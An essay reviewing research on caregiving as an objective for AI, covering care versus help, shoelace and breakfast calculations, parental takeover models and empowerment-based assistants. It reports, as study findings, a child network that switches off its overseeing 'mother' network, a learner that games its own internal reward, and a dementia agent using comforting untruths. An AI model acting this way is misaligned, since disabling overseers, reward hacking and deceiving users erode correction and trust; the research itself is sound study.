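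A person's goals can be their own even if other people influenced them. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) proposes a model in which a caregiver's feedback trains an internal source of reward in the learner, which keeps producing rewards when the caregiver is no longer there. In its simulations, this kept learners from losing the behaviour that the caregiver had taught them. If children learn anything like this, some of their lasting wants come from their parents. Parents therefore can't avoid Carroll and colleagues' question about which influences on a person's preferences are acceptable by leaving the child's preferences alone.

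### Caring, helping and teaching

In *Computational Principles of Caregiving*, Kleiman-Weiner (2024) describes caring actions as those that do the most for a person later, when that person has to act alone. His mathematical model has two periods, one with the caregiver and one without. Most models of helping focus instead on what the person gets now, and he argues that this kind of help can undermine autonomy.

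Suppose a five-year-old is struggling with her shoelaces ten minutes before school. Her father can help by tying them, or teach her by showing her how to make a bow. He can also start getting her ready earlier, so she has time to try and get it wrong, and keep her off the stairs while her laces are loose. Kleiman-Weiner says care differs from helping and teaching because it focuses on exploration and autonomy, which increase a person's capacity over time. Nobody can directly maximise how well the girl will manage on her own years later, so a caregiver in his account shapes her surroundings, reduces the risks and lets her explore safely. Care seems closer to teaching than to helping, because good teachers also let pupils explore.

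People seem to consider what will be useful later when they judge what a caregiver should do. *Preparing a learner for an independent future* (Sundar, Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) models a caregiver who plans several moves ahead and accepts short-term losses for the learner's sake. As the model predicted, participants preferred improving the learner's knowledge to immediate efficiency only when that knowledge would be valuable later. On this view, making the father with the steep stairs practise a bus route he will never use would not be kind.

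Some evidence suggests that help in the moment can do harm. Sierksma and Shutts (2025), in *The unintended negative consequences of help in childhood*, review research in which explicit instructions reduced children's exploration and their persistence at everyday tasks such as brushing their teeth. Children who receive more intrusive help also tend to do worse at school and be less motivated to finish difficult puzzles. These last two findings are correlations, and parents may intrude more because a child is already struggling. Sierksma and Shutts also say that seeking help clearly benefits children as they learn to manage their own learning. The problems arise mainly when help is intrusive or unrequested.

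Kleiman-Weiner says that in elder care the emphasis shifts from enhancing capacity to preserving it. This makes success harder to see. The girl's father can compare her bows this month with last month's, but the old man may be able to do less every month even with excellent care. The right comparison is with how he would have been without the care, which nobody can observe.

Exploration is also riskier for an old man than for a child. A child can learn from falling off a low wall, but an old man who falls on the stairs learns nothing new and may break a hip. Doing things for him can cause more harm too. If a carer takes over his cooking, he may lose the skill permanently, whereas a parent who ties a child's laces for another month only delays one.

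At the end of life, there may be no later period of independence to prepare for. Christian argues that care should enable people to stop needing it, and he accepts that hospice care can't quite do this. He thinks it keeps something of the spirit, because the caregiver still prepares the person, as far as possible, for an experience of their own, whether early adulthood or death. Such preparation is hard to fit into a model that scores a caregiver by how well the person later acts alone. A dying woman may never act alone again, but she can still decide who sits with her and how much pain she will accept to stay awake for them.

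An old person may also want to be useful. The *Introduction* describes two essays that argue for elder care that gives the need for autonomy and usefulness as much weight as the need for assistance. Christian likewise holds that care must empower people to care for each other. Suppose the father teaches his granddaughter chess on Saturdays. If a household robot starts teaching her and does it better, he can still walk, cook and choose as before, but he has lost something that mattered to him.

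### What goal inference leaves out

Christian grants that a goal-inferring robot reverses the pattern of dominance, because it takes on the goals of the less capable party, but he gives three reasons why this isn't enough for care.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning can learn only from what people are able to demonstrate, even if imperfectly, and the people who most need care may be able to demonstrate very little. If a father never goes up to his old study, a robot may conclude that he has no interest in it, when the last six stairs are too much for him.

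Asking people to compare options partly avoids this problem. Christian describes a 2017 collaboration between DeepMind and OpenAI that taught a simulated two-legged robot to do a backflip. People can't easily specify a backflip in numbers, and most can't perform one, but they can recognize one. The system showed a person pairs of video clips and asked which was closer to what they had in mind. After a few hundred comparisons over about an hour, the robot could do a backflip. The father could similarly say which of two ways of getting up the stairs he would prefer, but a baby couldn't, and neither could many people with advanced dementia.

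Christian's next reason is that much care consists of help that nobody has asked for or modelled, such as the rat traps. A patient who has seen no rats does nothing that would let an observer infer a wish for traps. A defender of goal inference could rightly reply that anyone would want to be rid of rats, but we know that from general facts about people and rats, not from the patient's behaviour.

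Caregiving also differs from helping with a task because it sometimes means refusing, and Christian asks what reward function a caregiver is pursuing when refusing. An assistant that infers a compulsive gambler's goals from his behaviour and adopts them will help him gamble. Christian considers several possible grounds for refusal, including what the person's future self would be grateful for, but each requires something beyond the goal that the person's present behaviour reveals.

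Gopnik also says that carers who know exactly what someone wants still recognise that the person's goals differ from their own and may conflict with them. They help the person get the resources to pursue those goals without simply adopting them. The daughter can pay for the second banister while wishing that her father would move. If she simply adopted his goal of staying, neither of them would worry about the stairs.

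In *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel questions a common idea of kindness, that you should put yourself in another person's place and so come to want what they want. His example is a host who loves cherry pie and is planning a party for a friend who loathes it and would rather have chocolate cake. If the host asks "what would I want?", they will choose the wrong dessert. They could imagine having the friend's tastes, but it would be simpler to ask what the friend likes. Schwitzgebel also finds the exercise somewhat self-centred, since it treats concern for others as displaced concern for oneself. He prefers an approach he finds in the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi, which starts with the concern people already feel for those close to them and extends it to others.

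Schwitzgebel is writing about how people come to care, and a robot has no self-interest to displace. But its designers could still make the cherry pie mistake by filling gaps in what the robot knows about someone with what they would want themselves. Mengzi's approach also suggests why sharing someone's wants may fall short of caring for them. A host who starts from concern for the friend pays attention to the friend's taste in cake because of that concern. The host would still have a reason to act if the friend were too ill to want anything, while an assistant that had only adopted the friend's goals would have none.

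Thomas and colleagues leave open whether people think pursuing someone's goals is enough to count as caring for them, or also look for asymmetry and intimacy. Their experiments suggest that even infants look for more than friendliness. In one, infants aged eight to ten months saw a puppet eat from the same orange slice as one woman and pass a ball back and forth with another. When the puppet cried, the infants looked first towards the woman who had shared the orange, although the researchers describe this finding as preliminary.

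In another experiment, a small cartoon character danced with a large character and another small one, touching both. When the first character showed distress, infants looked first and longer at the large character, as if they expected it to respond. They showed no such expectation when the characters danced without touching, or when the distressed character was large. Almost all the infants in this line of research were American, Canadian or European, so the pattern may not be universal.

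### Do children see refusing or withholding help as kind?

Tompkins and Powell, in *Early Evaluations of Caregivers Who Help and Hinder Safe and Dangerous Goals* (2025), studied how children judge a caregiver who acts against a child's wishes. They told American children stories about mothers and babies at a party. Some babies wanted to play with a basket of toys, and others with a basket of tools and sharp objects. The mother carried her baby either to the basket, which made the baby happy, or away from it, which upset the baby.

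The first experiment involved 32 four-year-olds at a science museum, and the second 48 four- and five-year-olds on video calls. The children rated what each mother did from 0 (very bad) to 5 (very good), so 2.5 was the midpoint. Their average ratings were:

| What the mother did | Age 4, museum | Age 4, video call | Age 5, video call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried the baby to the toys | 4.59 | 4.42 | 4.54 |
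| Carried the baby away from the toys | 1.06 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Carried the baby to the sharp objects | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Carried the baby away from the sharp objects | 3.09 | 3.46 | 4.42 |

At both ages, children firmly condemned the mother who helped her baby reach something dangerous. The five-year-olds, tested on video calls, clearly approved of the mother who prevented it, but the four-year-olds, tested at the museum, didn't rate her reliably above the midpoint. Tompkins and Powell suggest that the younger children may have been put off by the babies' distress, or may have found it hard to imagine what would have happened if the mother hadn't stepped in.

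The children were less sure when the danger was less obvious. In another pair of stories, the babies wanted to play with balloons, and the children weren't told whether the mothers considered balloons safe. Half of the children at the museum thought balloons were unsafe for babies. On average, these 16 children rated the mother who helped at 2.44 and the one who took her baby away at 2.13. Neither rating differed reliably from the midpoint.

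Children also have trouble refusing when they are the ones helping. Tompkins and Powell cite an experiment by Martin, Lin and Olson (2016) in which another child asked for chocolate that would make them feel sick. Five-year-olds overrode the request if they could offer fruit snacks instead, but handed over the chocolate if the only alternative was carrots.

None of this directly tests whether children see withheld help as kind. Carrying a baby away from scissors prevents an immediate injury, whereas a parent who stands by while a child struggles with a shoelace is withholding help so that the child learns a skill, which may take weeks. In the outline of the 2025 symposium, Powell announced research on whether children recognise the good intentions behind both hindering and withholding help, but gave no results.

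The published results suggest a problem for any robot that learns caregiving from the approval of the people it looks after, because the babies in the stories were happy while approaching sharp objects and upset on their way to safety.

### Why care is hard to specify

Four features of care make it difficult to turn into an objective for a machine:

- Care has no finishing point. The house in the Minecraft study is complete when every block is in place, but no arrangement of banisters completes the care of the father. Even stopping takes judgement. A parent who stops tying a seven-year-old's laces may be caring well, while someone who stops tying an old man's may be neglecting him.
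- The person's ends may still be forming, or may be fading. A toddler has no view about schooling for a carer to respect. A woman who has gardened all her life may stop asking to go outside as her memory fails, and her carer has to judge whether she has lost the wish or only the habit of asking.
- The benefits may appear long after the care. Gopnik describes "sleeper effects" in programmes of early childhood care, where gains in school test scores may fade after a few years but effects on health and imprisonment last longer. Someone who evaluated such a programme by test scores at age ten could conclude that it had failed.
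- Help can weaken the person who receives it, and carers are poor judges of when it will. At the same symposium, Shachnai and Leonard reported on more than 400 American parents of preschool children. The parents decided whether to take over a task partly by how able they thought the child was and how much they thought the child would gain from trying alone. They were often wrong about both, and stepped in when they didn't need to.

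## Can the aim of care be written as an objective?

Kleiman-Weiner judges a caregiver's actions by how well the person later manages alone, and this is definite enough to write as a formula. Suppose a caregiver and a person spend T days together, and the person then lives alone for N days. Let U(s, h) be the person's *utility*, a score for how good it is for them to take action h in state s. Most models of helping choose the caregiver's policy to maximise

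help = E[ Σ U(sₜ, hₜ) ], summed over days t = 1 to T,

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The care objective has the same form but covers only the days alone:

care = E[ Σ U(sₜ, hₜ) ], summed over days t = T + 1 to T + N.

The caregiver has gone by then, so it can raise this sum only through what it leaves behind, such as the person's skills and health, or a second banister on the stairs.

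Kleiman-Weiner set out the idea in a one-page abstract in 2024 and again in his part of the 2025 symposium outline by Gopnik and colleagues. He stated it in words both times, so the symbols above are a translation. In *Max Kleiman-Weiner*, his research fellow profile at the Jacobs Foundation, he says he aims to develop computational models of caregiving. The proposal is closer to a definition than to a finished theory, although he and his colleagues have built and tested models of parts of it.

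### Eight mornings of shoelaces

Take the five-year-old and her laces again. Her father is with her for eight school mornings, and then she has twenty mornings on her own. Her chance of tying a bow that holds starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.1 each time she tries, whether or not she succeeds, until it reaches 0.9. When her father ties the laces, the bow always holds but she learns nothing. A morning when the bow holds is worth 1, and any other morning is worth 0.

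If he ties them every time, she starts her mornings alone with a 0.2 chance of tying a good bow. Over the first eight mornings, she can expect 0.2 + 0.3 + … + 0.9 = 4.4 good bows. The other twelve, at 0.9 each, add 10.8. If he stands back, she makes those first eight attempts while he is there, and her chance is 0.9 on all twenty mornings alone.

| What the father does | Good bows in 8 mornings together | Good bows in 20 mornings alone | Total |
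|---|---|---|---|
| Ties the laces | 8 | 15.2 | 23.2 |
| Stands back | 4.4 | 18 | 22.4 |

The father should tie the laces if the aim is total success, but stand back under the care objective. Tying would still come out ahead on total success, by 0.8, if the girl had two hundred mornings alone instead of twenty, because she would learn in the first eight what she could have learned with her father. The two objectives differ on whether she should fail while he is there or later, when she is alone.

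If the objective is total success, a loose lace is equally bad whether her father is with her in the hallway or she is alone at the top of the stairs. If a good bow counts for at least about 1.3 times as much when she is alone, standing back becomes the better choice. Many parents would probably accept that weighting.

The care objective goes much further, since it gives the mornings with her father no weight. After seven attempts her chance is already 0.9, so by this objective it makes no difference whether he ties the laces on the eighth morning or sends her to school with them untied. Taken literally, it would also allow eight miserable mornings for a tiny improvement later. A usable objective would have to give some weight to both periods. Kleiman-Weiner says he wants to model how caregivers balance them, but the two abstracts don't give a weighting.

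The result is different for an old man who makes his own breakfast. Suppose he succeeds with probability 0.9, but each morning that someone makes it for him permanently lowers that probability by 0.1. After eight mornings of help, it is 0.1, so he can expect 2 breakfasts over the next twenty mornings alone, or 10 in total, including the eight made for him. If he makes his own throughout, he can expect 18 over those twenty mornings and 25.2 over all twenty-eight. Both objectives therefore favor letting him make his own breakfast, and a helper would choose wrongly only if it considered just the first eight mornings.

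### Why nobody can compute the best care

The shoelace problem is easy because only the number of attempts matters, so the father has nine plans to compare. If a bad failure could put the girl off trying for a few days, the order would matter too, and he would have to compare 2⁸, or 256, sequences of tying and standing back. With ten such choices a day for a year, the number of possible sequences would have more than a thousand digits.

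Kleiman-Weiner says that the best strategies are generally intractable, meaning that finding them would take an impractical amount of computation. This is partly because there are so many possible strategies. The father also can't observe his daughter's skill directly, so he has to plan using beliefs about it that change after each attempt he watches, and she is making plans of her own. In the model by Sundar and colleagues, the learner plans under uncertainty, and the caregiver takes that planning into account when planning how to change what the learner believes. A computer can do this for a small game, but a parent would have to do it for every skill at once, and for a world twenty years away.

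Kleiman-Weiner suggests borrowing approximations from machine learning. Each one replaces the person's later utility with something a caregiver can act on today.

Research on curriculum design proposes *graded challenges*, which are tasks ordered by difficulty so that the learner always has one just within reach. The father might start with a thick cord around a chair leg, then move to a shoe on the table and finally to the shoe on her foot. To do this, he only needs to estimate what she can nearly do. But someone still has to choose the skill that the curriculum teaches, and decide whether laces are worth learning when most children's shoes have Velcro.

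*Safe exploration* lets a learner try things freely except where the consequences would be unacceptable, which is why the girl's father kept her off the stairs. In Kleiman-Weiner's framework, some exposure to manageable risk may prepare a learner better than complete protection, so the limit on risk shouldn't be zero. But a limit only covers what the caregiver should prevent, not what to encourage, and an old man could be perfectly safe in his chair without ever exploring anything.

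An objective based on *empowerment*, roughly how much a person's actions influence what happens next, does not use utility at all. A girl who can tie her laces can go out to the garden or stay in, and her father can see that she has gained something without knowing which she prefers. Unlike graded challenges, empowerment gives the caregiver a direction without requiring them to choose a skill first.

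Developers of conversational agents have scored care within the conversation. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) trains a caregiver agent to talk to a simulated dementia patient, a language model that produces a reply and a description of the patient's behaviour after every turn. The agent's instructions include ten techniques from clinical practice, one of which is therapeutic fibbing, or telling a comforting untruth. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) describes an agent that estimates how vulnerable the user is and selects its replies using an "autonomy-preserving utility". On 400 test examples, its vulnerability estimates correlated with the correct values at 0.67.

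A computer can calculate both scores, but neither measures how the person gets on afterwards without the agent. Leaving that out may be right for someone with advanced dementia, for whom being calm this afternoon may matter more than later independence. It is more worrying for a lonely user with decades ahead, who might receive respectful replies every evening and see less and less of other people.

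### Whose utility is it?

The care objective contains U, which belongs to the person the girl will become, so a caregiver who maximises the objective still needs some idea of what she will value. The proposal therefore only postpones the question of goals.

The postponed question is easier in one way, because her father can know that she'll want her shoes to stay on without knowing whether she'll be a dancer or a plumber.

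It is harder in another way, because her later wants don't exist yet and her father helps to form them. He could teach her to tie bows, which gives her 18 good mornings out of 20. Or he could bring her up not to mind loose laces, so she is content on all 20. If U measures her contentment, the care objective scores the second upbringing higher. Carroll and colleagues found the same weakness in scoring an AI system by a person's final preferences, and moving the caregiver out of the house doesn't fix it.

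In *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, Hewson (2024) defines kindness as a motivation to maximise another's reward. Comparing his proposal with Kleiman-Weiner's, he sees no need to separate time with a caregiver from time without one. He argues that people's reward functions already include a desire for autonomy and freedom, and that an intelligent caregiver should be able to learn these functions from observation and feedback.

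The shoelace example gives Hewson some support. If the girl values a bow she tied herself 12 percent more than one her father tied, standing back is better even when judged by total success. But her father would have to find out how much more she values it, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to that preference as much as to any other. Hewson's own algorithm, which trains a language model on simulated conversations, assumes that the other person wants what the model wants. He admits that this will be far from the truth.

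### When do parents take over?

Parents make this choice many times a day, usually without thinking about the next twenty years. Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *When Bayesians take over*, model the decision. A child attempts a task again and again, and succeeds each time with a fixed probability that the parent doesn't know. The parent's average estimate of that probability is m = α / (α + β), where α and β are numbers that represent the parent's belief, and β goes up by one after each failure. Every further attempt costs c in time or frustration. If the child succeeds, the parent receives a reward R, which can include what the child learns and her sense of accomplishment. If the parent takes over, the task gets done but the reward K is smaller. The value of the parent's position is then

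V(β) = max{ −c + mR + (1 − m) V(β + 1), K },

and the parent takes over as soon as K is the larger of the two. Unlike the general problem of care, this one has a manageable solution, because everything depends on the number of failures. The researchers assume that the parent will give up waiting at some late point and work backwards from there.

Suppose the father begins with α = 1 and β = 1, so he gives his daughter an even chance of succeeding. Let R be 1, K be 0 and c be 0.22. His estimate of her chance falls to 1/3 after one failure, 1/4 after two and 1/5 after three. He then takes over, because the expected benefit of another attempt is 0.2, which is less than c. If he is late for work, so that c is 0.3, he takes over after two failures. If c is 0.22 but he cares twice as much about her doing it herself, so that R is 2, he takes over after eight.

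The researchers compared the model with the behaviour of 60 parents and their four- and five-year-olds at a children's museum. The children had to put on hockey gear, which none of them had worn before, in eleven steps. Parents took over more often on harder steps and when they rated their child as less capable. Half the parents first read a note saying that dressing helps children develop life skills such as problem-solving. They took over less than the other half, whose note said that dressing up would help their child engage with the museum. Among parents who thought their child very capable, neither the difficulty of the step nor the note made a clear difference. The full model reproduced these patterns, but versions without the parent's beliefs or the difficulty of the steps did not.

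This is a fairly weak test because the researchers fitted two of the model's parameters to the same data. They also asked parents about their child's ability after the dressing. A father who had just fastened most of the straps himself might therefore have rated his daughter's ability lower.

The effect of the note is better established, because the researchers assigned the notes at random. Shachnai, Leonard and two colleagues had already reported it in *Pointing out learning opportunities reduces overparenting* (2025). In *Over-engaged parenting and science achievement in early childhood*, a summary of the wider project, Leonard and Shachnai report that the note reduced taking over by 50 percent, a large effect for a few sentences of text. They say that results on the long-term effects of overparenting on children's persistence and achievement in science are still to come.

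The model describes what parents do, not what good care is. The child in it never gets better at the task. Whatever she learns is part of R, a number the parent supplies, so the model represents her whole time alone only by how much the parent thinks it matters.

Parents are often wrong about such matters. In *Parents underestimate young children's abilities which may undermine their parenting practices*, Shachnai, Belluck and Leonard (2025) asked 100 American parents how much of various multi-step tasks their four- or five-year-old could do without physical help. On average, the estimates were about 20 percentage points below what children of that age can do. Parents also guessed that the hockey gear would take a child five and a half minutes, when it takes less than three. In two further studies, with 109 parents in all, those who thought their child less capable were more likely to take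 over and gave less encouragement to act independently. Earlier research found that parents overestimate young children on simple tasks such as counting objects, so the bias isn't general pessimism about what children can do.

A low estimate can also prevent its own correction. If the father had begun by giving his daughter a chance of 1/4 instead of 1/2, with α = 1 and β = 3, he would have taken over after a single failure and missed the later attempts that might have changed his mind. A robot that learned caregiving by copying parents would probably learn to do the same.

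Taking over can be the right choice. Gopnik and colleagues' outline describes a consistent pattern of lower-income parents taking over more. In the survey of 100 parents, how much they underestimated their children did not vary with income, so a lower opinion of the child probably doesn't explain the pattern. Shachnai and Leonard are studying whether these parents have different beliefs about the costs. A mother who loses pay if she misses the bus has a high c, and on some mornings she may be right to tie her child's laces.

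### When is someone ready to be alone?

The care formula takes the date of the caregiver's departure as given. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest a way of choosing it, based on their model of how a caregiver's feedback becomes an internal source of reward. In their simulations, a learner moves around a five-by-five grid and a caregiver rewards it for reaching a green square. The more feedback the learner gets, the more accurate its internal model of the caregiver's rewards becomes. But feedback costs the caregiver effort and may delay the learner's productive life. If B(n) is the benefit to the learner of n pieces of feedback and C(n) is their cost, the learner is ready when

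dB/dn < dC/dn,

which means that the next piece of feedback would cost more than it is worth.

The same reasoning can be used to decide when the girl with the shoelaces is ready to tie them alone. Her first attempt with her father present adds 0.7 to the number of good bows she can expect when alone. The next adds 0.6, and the gain keeps shrinking until the seventh attempt adds 0.1 and the eighth adds nothing. If a morning of supervision counts as a loss equal to a quarter of a good bow, she is ready after five attempts, when her chance of success is 0.7. Under this rule, a caregiver should leave while the learner is still improving.

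A caregiver that leaves much too early can leave the learner pursuing the wrong behavior. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal model on a twelfth of the usual feedback, the learner collected more and more internal reward after the caregiver left, while reaching the green square less and less often. It had settled into a loop of movements that its faulty model scored highly, so anyone monitoring only its internal reward would have thought it was doing well.

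The rule is hard to apply to people. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner accept that a learner can estimate B only weakly because the future is uncertain, and suggest that cultural evolution could estimate its average value. They also assume that the caregiver is passing on values worth having. The rule may also fail for an old man, because it works only if the benefit of more care eventually falls below its cost. As his strength declines, each month of care may be worth more than the last, in which case he would never count as ready.

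### Hinton's mother and child

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, has argued since August 2025 that AI needs "maternal instincts" and should relate to people as a mother relates to her child. In the preprint *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (November 2026) argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. He has one neural network, the mother, bring up another, the child, to care for simulated people who get thirsty. The child network can bring them water or carry on with a task of its own that earns it a reward.

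The mother network stops the child whenever it proposes something harmful, and trains it to reproduce her judgements. What the child learns is a "future-preserving" measure, which grades an action by the least harm that the child can still guarantee after taking it. Let ℓ(s, a) be the grade for the immediate effect of action a in state s. It is 1 if nobody comes to harm, 0.2 if someone doesn't get water in time, and 0 if someone drinks poisoned water. The full grade is

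g(s, a) = min{ ℓ(s, a), min over s′ of max over b of g(s′, b) },

where s′ is any state that could follow and b any action available there. The calculation assumes the worst about what happens next and the best about what the network then does.

Suppose Anna needs water within two steps and the only water is poisoned. If the child network spends a step on its own task, nobody has been harmed yet, so the immediate grade is 1. But on the next step it could only poison her or leave her thirsty, so the full grade is 0.2. Replacing the poisoned water keeps the grade at 1. If any action has a grade of at least 0.5, the network must choose from the actions that do. It therefore replaces the water, however much reward its own task offers.

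Balogh uses a veto because a penalty can always be too small. If the network receives a reward of 3 for serving someone and a penalty of 1,000 for harming someone, harm becomes worthwhile once the reward for its own task exceeds 1,003. In one test he removed the mother and raised the reward for the child's own task from 2 to 60. Over five runs, the child's learned measure never permitted an action that the correct measure would have ruled out. The veto does not protect the mother. In a version where the child can switch her off during its upbringing, it does so when the reward for care is less than about 82 percent of the reward for its own task.

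The set-up resembles Kleiman-Weiner's two periods, since the mother leaves and the test is what happens afterwards, but here the machine becomes independent. Anna never learns to fetch her own water, and a network that brought her every glass for the rest of her life could have a perfect record. The measure couldn't settle the shoelace question either. If a loose lace counts as a harm, tying it for the girl would get the same grade as standing back once she is on her own, because in the worst case she fails on some later morning either way.

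The future-preserving measure is therefore closer to safe exploration, and is not a rival way of writing Kleiman-Weiner's objective, because it limits harm without specifying the aim. It requires no estimate of anyone's utility, since Balogh fixes the list of harms before learning begins. He can do this because the people in his world need only to get clean water on time.

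## How can an assistant help by increasing a person's control?

Kleiman-Weiner suggests empowerment as one approximation of care. An assistant can try to increase a person's empowerment without a list of goals or harms. The definition of empowerment uses *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information is measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty that a yes-or-no answer removes when both answers are equally likely.

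Suppose the woman with the robot stands in a hall with four open doors, which lead to the kitchen, the bathroom, the bedroom and the living room. She has four possible actions, one for walking towards each door. Her daughter, on the phone, wants to work out which room she went into. If her mother is equally likely to choose any door, the daughter needs two yes-or-no questions. If the daughter already knows which door her mother walked towards, she needs none, so the action carries 2 bits of information about the room.

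If A is the action and S′ the situation that follows, mutual information is

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

H(S′) is the uncertainty about the situation before knowing the action, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains after knowing it. H(S′) is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the situations, where p is each situation's probability. For four equally likely rooms, H(S′) is 2 bits. H(S′ | A) is zero here because each action always leads to one particular room.

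Mutual information depends on the woman's habits. If she goes to the kitchen seven times out of ten and to each of the other rooms once, her daughter is less uncertain beforehand about where she will go, and the mutual information is only 1.36 bits. It also depends on how reliably her actions work. If the lights are out and she is so disoriented that she ends up in a random room whichever door she heads for, the uncertainty beforehand is still 2 bits, but the mutual information is zero because knowing her action removes none of that uncertainty.

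### From mutual information to empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in *Empowerment* (2005) as a measure of how well placed any animal or machine is. They noticed that sugar helps a bacterium, status helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person for a similar reason, which is that each gives its owner more options. In the board game Othello, strategy improved when players discovered the value of mobility, the number of moves open to them. But counting moves isn't enough in general, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore defined empowerment as

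E = max I(A; S′), taken over every way of choosing the actions.

This is the most information that an agent's action could carry about what happens next. Engineers use the same formula to calculate the capacity of a communication channel, which is the most information that a channel such as a noisy telephone line can reliably transmit. Here, the action is the message sent and the later situation is what is received.

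In the full definition, A is a sequence of n actions and S′ is what the agent's sensors register n steps later. What counts as control therefore depends on what the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left or the right hand. Both actions have the same result if the agent senses only the visible page, but different results if it also feels which hand moved.

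Taking the maximum removes the effect of habit. The woman who nearly always goes to the kitchen still has 2 bits of empowerment, because she could use the other doors. *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), compares this to owning a corkscrew, which most people would rather have than not, even if they have no bottle to open and don't plan to buy one. Klyubin and colleagues recommend this preference in the title of their companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*.

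Now suppose boxes block the doors to the bedroom and the living room. If the woman walks towards either, she stays in the hall, so her four actions have only three results: the kitchen, the bathroom and the hall. When every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results, which here is log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits. She would reach this maximum number of bits by choosing each open door a third of the time and each blocked door a sixth of the time. Choosing all four equally often would give only 1.5 bits, because she would end up in the hall half the time.

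A robot that moves one of the boxes raises her empowerment to 2 bits, and it doesn't need to know which room she wants. Moving the other box adds nothing. With one door blocked there are already four results, three rooms and the hall, and with every door open there are four rooms but no action that leaves her in the hall. The last box matters only if the designer also lists standing still as an action:

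| Doors blocked | Empowerment with four actions | Empowerment if she can also stand still |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2.32 |

A small choice about how to describe the woman's actions can therefore determine whether the robot clears the last door. The logarithm also means that each further door adds less. If standing still counts as an action, the robot gains 1 bit by clearing the first door but only 0.32 bits by clearing the fourth, even if the fourth leads to the bathroom.

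### Rewarding a robot for someone else's empowerment

Researchers first used empowerment mainly to motivate an agent to act on its own behalf. Some evidence suggested that people value empowerment too. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies in which people associated low empowerment in a control task with frustration, and performed better when their empowerment was high. Others had proposed that a machine could increase a person's empowerment, for example as a companion character in a computer game. In *AvE*, Du and colleagues developed this proposal into a general method of assistance, and believed they were the first to use it successfully with real people.

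Their assistant learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

R = R₀ + c × E(human).

R₀ covers everything else the designers want, such as avoiding collisions. E(human) is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment in the current state, and c sets how much that estimate counts.

In the hall with two blocked doors, suppose the effort of moving a box lowers the robot's reward by 0.3, and clearing one door raises the woman's empowerment by 0.42 bits. If c is 1, the robot gains 0.12 overall and should move the box. If c is 0.5, the increase in empowerment adds only 0.21 to the reward, so the robot should leave the box where it is. This example covers a single moment, but the actual method adds up rewards over time, so the robot could also gain from a longer job that leaves the woman with more control for the rest of the day.

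E is hard to calculate quickly enough. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the probability of each action to increase the mutual information. According to the paper, this takes too much computation for a robot to do while it operates. The number of action sequences grows very fast with their length, and six possible actions give about 60 million sequences of ten. The positions and speeds of a real machine also vary continuously, so a designer can't list every state in a table. An assistant that learns alongside a person would have to repeat the calculation at one state after another while the person waits.

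Du and colleagues replaced the calculation with a rough substitute. The computer simulates a fixed number of random actions from the current state and records the end state. It repeats this several times and calculates the *variance* of the end states, which measures how spread out they are. The variance replaces E in the reward. Earlier work counted the different end states, but that count is meaningless when positions vary continuously, because almost no two end states are identical.

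To check the stand-in, Du and colleagues compared it with known empowerment values for a swinging pendulum. Both were highest when the pendulum was balanced upright. The researchers left a rigorous study of the stand-in to later work.

### The grid world

Du and colleagues tested the method in the same grid world where a robot that guessed the destination sometimes put a block on it. They again boxed in the simulated person, either in a corner or in the centre, and compared the goal-inferring robots with one that tried to maximise the person's empowerment.

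The world was small enough to estimate empowerment without the variance shortcut. The robot simulated 1,000 random futures, counted the different end states of the person and the blocks, and took the logarithm of that count. The simulation let the person step into any free neighbouring square, but used no information about their destination or how they chose their steps. The researchers also tested the variance shortcut and an "oracle" robot that was given the destination.

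| Robot's method | Corner: success, average steps | Centre: success, average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two, including the right one | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 | 55%, 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square | 90%, 4.35 | 50%, 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100%, 5.24 | 100%, 4.8 |
| Increases the stand-in | 99%, 8.79 | 100%, 6.71 |
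| Knows the destination | 100%, 4.1 | 100%, 1.91 |

When goal inference had a short, correct list of possible goals, it was as reliable as the empowerment method and faster. On their project page, Du and colleagues call the difference slight, but in the centre the person needed nearly twice as many steps with the empowerment method. A robot that has correctly inferred that someone is heading left can clear the left side first, but a robot that only increases empowerment doesn't use the person's goal to choose a side.

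The step counts leave out failed trials, so they make goal inference look better than it was when the list was wrong or included every square. In the centre, the robot that considered every square averaged 2.27 steps in its successful trials, but half its trials ran for 1,000 steps without success. Including those would raise the average to about 501.

The empowerment robot avoided this failure because a block next to the person leaves them fewer places to go. Du and colleagues point out that it would also have helped the people whom goal inference had left stuck, because moving the block off their destination would have increased their empowerment. An assistant could therefore infer goals while the evidence is good and switch to increasing empowerment when the person gets stuck. They proposed such combinations as future work.

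These results show that goal inference can fail badly and that increasing control can avoid the failure, but they give little evidence of how often either would happen in a home. The grid contained little except free squares and blocks, so giving the person more places to go almost always helped. An anonymous reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper made a similar point about both of its experiments and asked about environments with hazards. If the grid had an open cellar door, for instance, clearing the way to it would count as an improvement even though the person could fall in.

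### Landing a spacecraft

In the other experiment, people played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A flight fails if the craft crashes, leaves the screen or runs out of time. The artificial copilot could replace the player's input with its own only when it estimated that the player's choice was worse than the best one by a set margin.

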